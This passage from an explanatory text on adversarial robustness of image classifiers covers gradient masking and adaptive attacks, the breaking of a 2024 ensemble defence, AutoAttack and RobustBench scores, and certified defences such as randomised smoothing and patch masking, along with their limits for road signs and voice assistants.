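*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, showed that the problem extended far beyond distillation. Gradients are obfuscated, or masked, when adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead an attack towards the nearest ones. Biggio and colleagues had encountered an early case in 2013 in their attack on PDF files.

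A defence can mask its gradients by pushing the scores to extremes, as distillation does. An attacker can then use the scores in place of the confidences, which avoids the rounding to zero. A defence can also alter each input at random, so that every calculation gives a different gradient. Averaging the gradient over many random alterations, which is expectation over transformation again, removes most of the randomness. A third kind of defence includes an operation such as rounding, which has no useful gradient because its output stays constant and then jumps. The attacker can substitute a smooth operation when computing each step, as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression in their work on speech.

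Choosing among these remedies requires knowing how the defence works. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues tested such attacks against recently published defences. One of the defences, ME-Net, reconstructs each image before classifying it. Its gradients produced perturbations that people could interpret, which many researchers regard as a sign of robustness, but it had little robustness on CIFAR-10 once the attack accounted for the reconstruction.

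Tramèr's group observed that breaking a defence no longer required new ideas. An evaluator could try known techniques in turn until one worked or none were left. If that is right, a defence's designers can do the same before they publish.

### An ensemble from 2024

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that looked stronger than it was. Its classifier examines several copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise added. It takes a separate prediction from each of several layers of the network and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. The rule first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then uses the third-highest score for each class, where most ensembles would use the average. If an attack distorts the predictions of a few layers, those layers should then have little influence on the result.

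The defence needed no adversarial training, and its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72 per cent, close to the record. More persuasively, when an attack started from a blank picture and could change it without limit to produce the label "cat", the result had features that looked like a cat's. This suggested that the gradients were informative and that the model relied on the same features as people.

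Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its designers' published code and attacked it in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images altered by up to 8 grey levels. AutoAttack, in the second row, is a standard set of attacks that the designers had also used. Each of the last three rows adds something to the row above.

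| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and averaging, and a loss based on scores | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The change that most improved the attack on CIFAR-10 was leaving out CrossMax while computing the perturbations. The perturbations still worked when the researchers put CrossMax back, so it had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

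Existing checks would have revealed the problem. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, the surface was full of spikes, and it became much smoother when they switched off the randomness. In a second test, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find all of these examples, but the attack from the original evaluation found 60 per cent.

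Zhang and colleagues could not re-evaluate the larger models behind the 72 per cent figure, because the designers had not released them, so they tested a version that started from 61.8 per cent. They also did not test the designers' combination of the ensemble with adversarial training. The first version of their report contained a serious error, because their program ran several attacks in succession and measured the limit afresh for each one, so the total change could grow far beyond 8 grey levels. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original defence and data.

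Zhang and colleagues conclude that among defences without a mathematical guarantee, only those based on adversarial training have lasted. (Some other defences come with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label.)

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Results from different papers are hard to compare if each group chooses and tunes its own attacks. Croce and Hein therefore released AutoAttack in 2020. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), researchers adopted it because its settings are fixed, it checks automatically whether an attack has finished improving, and it combines four quite different attacks:

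- Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the ordinary loss.
- A targeted version of Auto-PGD with a loss based on the ratio between differences in scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the trick behind defensive distillation has no effect on it.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which changes square areas of the picture at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients do not stop it.

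An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by this score. It excludes classifiers that use randomness or run an optimisation for each input, since such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The 2024 ensemble would not qualify in its original form. The organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks and record the lowest accuracy found for each classifier.

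Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the leaderboard in July 2026. One method held the record in all four categories.

| Images | Limit on the change | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 norm of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 grey levels | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | 4 grey levels | 62.12% | 78.80% |

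Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) report these scores in *MeanSparse*. They took the leading classifiers, which others had already trained on adversarial examples, and added an operation before each nonlinear function. The operation replaces each value that is close to its average over the training images with that average, and leaves other values unchanged. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the average carry little information about the label, but that attackers can exploit them. The operation raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent.

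Most of the record on each collection thus comes from adversarial training. The last point or two is less certain because the new operation has a gradient of zero near the average. Amini and colleagues added it only after training for the same reason. Testing with Square Attack gives some protection against a false result. A stronger check would be to compute the attack on the network without the operation and then apply it to the full network, as Zhang's group did with CrossMax.

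*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the classifier by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10. That classifier scored 73.71 per cent, and Amini's group modified it, so the two rankings differ by less than two points.

### How much scale can achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 73.71 per cent by working out how robustness depends on the size of the network and the amount of training data. They trained eight sizes of network on up to 100 million artificial pictures from image generators and fitted the results to

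loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images, while A, B, a, b and E are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E stays the same. A fuller version of the formula also accounts for how closely the artificial images resemble real ones.

According to the formula, an earlier leading model, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69 per cent, was too large for the amount of data it had used. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computing, reached 71.59 per cent. The record model used far more computing and 300 million different artificial pictures.

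The same formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better training methods and network designs, not just more computing.

They then asked why the curve should level off, and looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had beaten their best classifier. Three team members labelled the altered images and got about 64 per cent right on average, 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. Some of the altered images no longer showed anything clear, and others looked to people like the wrong class, such as a horse that had come to resemble another animal. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 invalid because the original label no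 longer fitted. Without those images, their classifier's robust accuracy would be 79.49 per cent.

If people could label all the other altered test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. This agreement is weak evidence, because it rests on three people who worked on the project and on a curve extended far beyond any network yet trained. The evidence for the invalid images is stronger, because readers can look at them. They show that a change of 8 grey levels is not always harmless in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Attacks on a robust classifier seem especially likely to produce invalid images, because they have to change features that people also use.

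Progress on the leaderboard has been slow since then. When Bunzel examined it in July 2026, its newest model dated from 2024, though that may partly reflect which models researchers submit. Work on new defences continues. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which takes another approach to robustness, still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench.

### What the scores leave out

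A score of 75 per cent means that an attacker can still defeat the best classifier on one CIFAR-10 picture in four, with changes of at most 8 grey levels. In the 2025 comparison of training methods, the robust accuracy of a smaller network with ten-step adversarial training fell from 47 per cent at 8 grey levels to 22 per cent at 16 and 11 per cent at 32. The MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues withstood changes of 0.3, the limit used in its training, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond it.

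Many of the attacks described earlier fall outside these limits. AutoAttack, as RobustBench runs it, does not try stickers, lasers, ultrasonic commands or rotations. Even turning a picture by a few degrees exceeds the limits, because it changes pixel values along every sharp edge by far more than 8 levels. A robust accuracy of 75 per cent therefore does not estimate how often a classifier would withstand a sticker, a rotated sign or an attack on its sensor.

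A buyer also learns little from the scores about how much accuracy a robust classifier loses on unaltered images. Papers on robust classifiers normally report accuracy on these images, but Bunzel notes that they rarely compare it with an ordinary classifier's. He made that comparison for all 186 robust models on the leaderboard. On average, those trained for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 grey levels were 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, and those trained for ImageNet were 18 points less accurate.

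Part of this gap comes from comparing older or smaller designs with the best available. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gaps narrowed to 7.6 and 8.5 points. For about half of the models across all categories, he used a related design because nobody had published the ordinary accuracy of the exact one. The 41 exact matches in the CIFAR-10 group gave a gap of 7.9 points, so the substitutes probably did not distort the CIFAR-10 average much.

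When ordinary accuracy is high, a drop of a few percentage points can multiply the number of mistakes. On 1,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the best ordinary classifier would make about 5 mistakes and the most robust one about 64. If someone attacked all 1,000 with changes of up to 8 grey levels, the robust classifier would get about 247 wrong and an undefended one nearly all of them. Whether adversarial training is worth the extra mistakes on unaltered pictures therefore depends on how often such attacks occur and how much harm each mistake would do.

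## Defences that come with a mathematical guarantee

A robust accuracy score holds only until someone finds a better attack, as happened with the 2024 ensemble. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no attack of a given size can succeed. For a classifier f and an image x, the proof gives a certified radius R such that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ with a norm smaller than R.

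A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same under any attack within a given radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it does not guarantee that the label is right. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. The true robust accuracy may be higher, because a missing proof does not mean that an adversarial example exists.

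### Checking the network itself

An exact verifier either proves that no perturbation within the limit changes the label or finds one that does. Many networks are linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so the check would be easy if the verifier knew which units were on. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off combinations. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but Huang, Kroening and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. By 2019, the largest networks that exact methods could handle had about 100,000 units, and these had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

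Bound propagation is faster but less precise. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take under attack and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could output. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no attack within those pixel ranges can change the label.

The ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose a pixel value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but a program that stores only the ranges has to allow for the extremes 0.4 − 0.6 and 0.6 − 0.4, so it reports a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers until the ranges for different classes overlap and the program can't prove that the classification stays the same.

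Another approach uses a Lipschitz constant, L, a limit on how much the network can amplify any change to its input. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of such networks, gives a certificate that for the L2 norm becomes

R = (highest score − second-highest score) ÷ (L√2).

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) warns that multiplying the limits for the separate layers usually makes L far too large. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues calculated a product of about 790,000 for AlexNet. With that L, a lead of 10 points would certify a radius of only 0.000009.

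Designers can instead build networks in which L is 1 from the start, so that a lead of 1 point certifies a radius of 0.71. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet and report gains of up to 8 per cent in certified accuracy over earlier networks of this kind. Size remains a concern for verification tools in general. In 2025, eight teams entered the annual competition that compares these tools, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still list scalability and speed as its measures.

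### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so the network can be any size. The program makes many copies of an image and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. An ordinary classifier f labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for this method, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the votes alone.

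With two classes, suppose f gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half. The majority label then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it.

To see why, think of the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud, and the attack succeeds if the winning label loses its majority there. The defender knows only p, so the proof has to allow for the least favourable classifier with that share. Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all its other answers on the side the cloud is moving towards. The boundary starts at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud. After the move, the winning label's share is

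Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. This is above one half as long as the expression in the outer brackets is positive, which gives the radius.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error, but they had to assume a flat boundary. The guarantee holds for any classifier f because a flat boundary is the worst case. With more than two classes, the defender can group all the losing labels into one class and use the same formula.

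Suppose σ is 0.5 and the winning label's share is at least 99 per cent. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the certified radius is about 1.16. A change of one grey level to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has an L2 norm of 1.52, so this certificate would not cover a change like the one that turned the panda into a gibbon. Covering it would require a share of about 99.88 per cent. The certificate covers larger changes to fewer values, such as a change of 8 grey levels to 1,000 values.

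#### Samples, abstention and lost accuracy

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share. They allowed a 0.1 per cent chance that the bound was too high, so the guarantee is statistical. If the bound is not above one half, the program abstains.

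The number of noisy copies limits the certified radius even if every vote agrees. At a noise level of σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote from 100 copies certifies a radius of 0.75, and one from 100,000 copies certifies about 1.9. Larger radii therefore need more noise as well as more copies.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics processor, so certifying the 50,000 pictures in the collection's usual test set would take more than 1,500 hours. Predicting a label without a radius is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, during which a car at 30 mph would travel two metres, but the program abstained on 12 per cent of pictures. It abstained on 4 per cent with 1,000 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can also exploit abstention, because a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius cannot change the majority label but can make the vote so close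 that the program abstains.

The noise also hides detail that the classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy pictures, but accuracy without any attack was only 67 per cent with σ = 0.25, 57 per cent with σ = 0.5 and 44 per cent with σ = 1.

### Removing the noise before classifying

One remedy is to clean up each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. The guarantee still holds because it applies to any function f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. An early version from 2020 used specially trained denoisers and certified 33 per cent of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5.

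Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced these with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. They matched its noise setting to σ, ran the model once on each copy and passed the result to a public classifier, without retraining either model. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose to 71.1 per cent, and accuracy without an attack was 82.8 per cent.

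An image generator normally removes noise over many steps, which produces sharper pictures, but for this defence a single step usually worked better. Using many steps adds fresh noise at every step and replaces lost details with made-up ones, while a single step leaves the picture blurry but mostly faithful. When the noise is heavy, even a single step can add features of the wrong class, and Carlini and colleagues suggest this is why their method did badly at large radii.

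Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to handle the denoiser's mistakes. For each training picture, they searched for noise that would still mislead the classifier after denoising, then trained the classifier on the denoised picture. This is adversarial training with the attack applied to the noise. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

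| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best other method listed in 2022 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57% | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% | 29% |

Carlini and colleagues claim the best results for radii up to 2, but by their own figures another method was slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2. The 2025 figures come from only 100 pictures, so a score of 74 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The apparent record at a radius of 0.5 may therefore be chance, but the improvement at 1.5 is too large to dismiss as chance.

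Certified scores are well below those of defences tested only by attack. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 limit of 0.5, the leading classifier on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 87.28 per cent, while Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5 per cent after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised pictures. Some of the difference may be due to attacks that nobody has found, and some arises because the proof's bounds are conservative. The 8-grey-level limit common on that leaderboard is even harder to certify with smoothing. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by that amount produces a change with an L2 norm of 1.74, and even at a radius of 1, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 46.6 per cent.

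Researchers have also recently tried to reduce the computation that certification needs. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the votes, then uses a calibration step to turn its predictions into radii that hold with high probability. This type of calibration normally assumes that new pictures resemble those used to set it up, but an attacker need not supply such pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster, but it treats the network as linear near each image. Its certificates are weaker than those from sampling unless the proof accounts for the error in that approximation.

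### Covering up a sticker

An L2 certificate is little use against an adversarial patch. A square patch that covers 2 per cent of a 224 by 224 picture is about 32 pixels wide. Turning all of it from black to white is a change with an L2 norm of about 55, far beyond any radius in the table. But a patch leaves the rest of the picture untouched, so a defence can try to cover the patch.

*PatchCleanser* does this without knowing where the patch is. It uses a set of masks large enough, and close enough together, that at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever it lies. If the picture is n pixels wide, the patch at most p pixels wide, and the defender can afford k mask positions along each side, then

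distance between masks: s = (n − p + 1) ÷ k, rounded up,

width of each mask: m = p + s − 1.

For a 32-pixel patch and six positions along each side, s is 33 and m is 64. This gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8 per cent of the picture. Three positions along each side give only nine masks, but each hides 18 per cent and is more likely to cover something needed to classify the picture correctly.

The defence then works in two rounds:

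1. It applies each mask in turn and has the classifier label every masked picture. If all the labels agree, that label is the answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each picture whose label differs from the majority and applies every mask to it again. If all these doubly masked pictures keep the same label, that label is the answer.
3. If no minority label passes this test, the majority label from the first round is the answer.

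The guarantee depends on a check the defender makes beforehand on the clean picture. If the classifier labels it correctly under every possible pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can make the defence mislabel it.

The proof relies on some mask always covering the whole patch. In the first round, the picture with that mask gets the correct label, so the labels can never all agree on a wrong one. In the second round, a wrong minority label comes from a picture in which some of the patch is still visible. One of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label, and this disagreement eliminates the wrong one. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes the test because the picture without the patch keeps that label under every second mask. If the correct label is in the majority, it becomes the final answer because every wrong minority label has been eliminated.

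On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* correctly classified 83.9 per cent of unaltered pictures and had a certified accuracy of 62.1 per cent against a patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. It needs no random sampling and never abstains. However, its check requires the clean picture and its correct label, so it can show how many test pictures are safe but not whether a new one is. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking defence that can certify its answer for a picture that already contains a patch.

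Road signs were much harder than ImageNet. Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied the method to the German sign collection from the sticker experiments. With ordinarily trained classifiers, it certified only 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of the pictures, because a single mask can hide the small central symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. When they trained the classifiers on pictures covered by pairs of masks, especially masks over the centre, one network's certified accuracy rose from 4.8 to 60 per cent.

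When attacked with real computed patches, the original version still labelled 74.6 per cent of the pictures correctly, and the new one 85.7 per cent. A low certified accuracy therefore does not mean that a defence is easy to break.

### Cars and voice assistants

Both kinds of certificate cover only how a classifier labels a picture it has been given. In a car, other software first has to find the sign. The stickers designed for detectors in 2018 stopped the detector from reporting a stop sign at all, so even a certified classifier would have had no sign to label.

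The limits these guarantees place on the attack also fit road signs poorly. Attacks on stop signs have used several separate stickers, while the results for masking assume a single square patch. Masking can allow for several patches, but then it has to hide more of the sign. It cannot protect against an altered poster that covers the whole sign, because it would have to hide everything. L2 certificates, like the limits on RobustBench, do not cover changes in viewing angle. Neither guarantee covers a fake sign on a billboard, because there is no real sign whose label the defence could preserve.

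Voting suits speech less well than images because a recogniser can output any sentence, so noisy copies of a long recording may produce many slightly different transcripts with no majority. Żelasko and colleagues found that smoothing made a recogniser more robust to the attacks they tried, but this does not prove that it would resist other attacks. Even a perfect certificate for the recogniser would not stop a command sent by ultrasound or laser, because the recogniser transcribes such commands correctly.
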